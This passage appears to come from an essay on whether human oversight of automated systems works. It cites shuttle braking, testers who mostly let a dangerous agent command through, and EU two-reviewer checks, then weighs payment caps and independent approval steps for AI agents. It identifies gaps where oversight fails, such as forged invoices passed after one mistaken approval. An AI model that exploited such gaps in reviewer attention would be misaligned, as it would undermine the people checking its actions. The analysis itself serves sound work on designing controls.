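Much of the evidence from shuttles and agents supports him. Nobody could have stopped the Columbus shuttle more gently once it had begun to brake, and 86 per cent of Anthropic's testers let the dangerous command through. Adding people may not help much. Article 14 requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications separately. But if each reviewer missed 86 per cent of errors, the two together would still miss about 74 per cent, even if their mistakes were independent. The second reviewer wouldn't help at all in cases where both accepted the same forged document.

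Munich's safety drivers and the participants in Yan's experiment did better. The mixed evidence supports Green's demand for proof that oversight works in each case, but it doesn't show that oversight never works.

Limits on the agents can protect the company even when the clerk notices nothing. If both agents went wrong for a whole day, they could pay out at most €40,000 without approval, provided the payment software enforced the cap. If the company could not afford to lose that much, lowering the cap would protect it more reliably than telling the clerk to be careful.

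The cap does not cover payments that the clerk approves. A forged invoice for €50,000 can be paid after a single mistaken approval, so Green's objection applies there in full. The company can answer it by barring the agent from preparing payments above its limit if clerks miss more than one in ten of the planted faults. An employee then prepares those payments from the original order, without seeing the agent's answer, and a manager releases them. The company loses part of the saving that justified using the agent.

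Limits can also have side effects. The shuttles' low speed led other drivers to overtake them and cut in. Similarly, a low payment limit for an agent may lead staff to approve requests in bulk or ask for a higher limit before the evidence supports it. Limits work best where software can measure the possible harm. A cap in euros is easy to enforce on payments, but no equally simple cap exists for an agent that gives medical advice or writes code for other companies.
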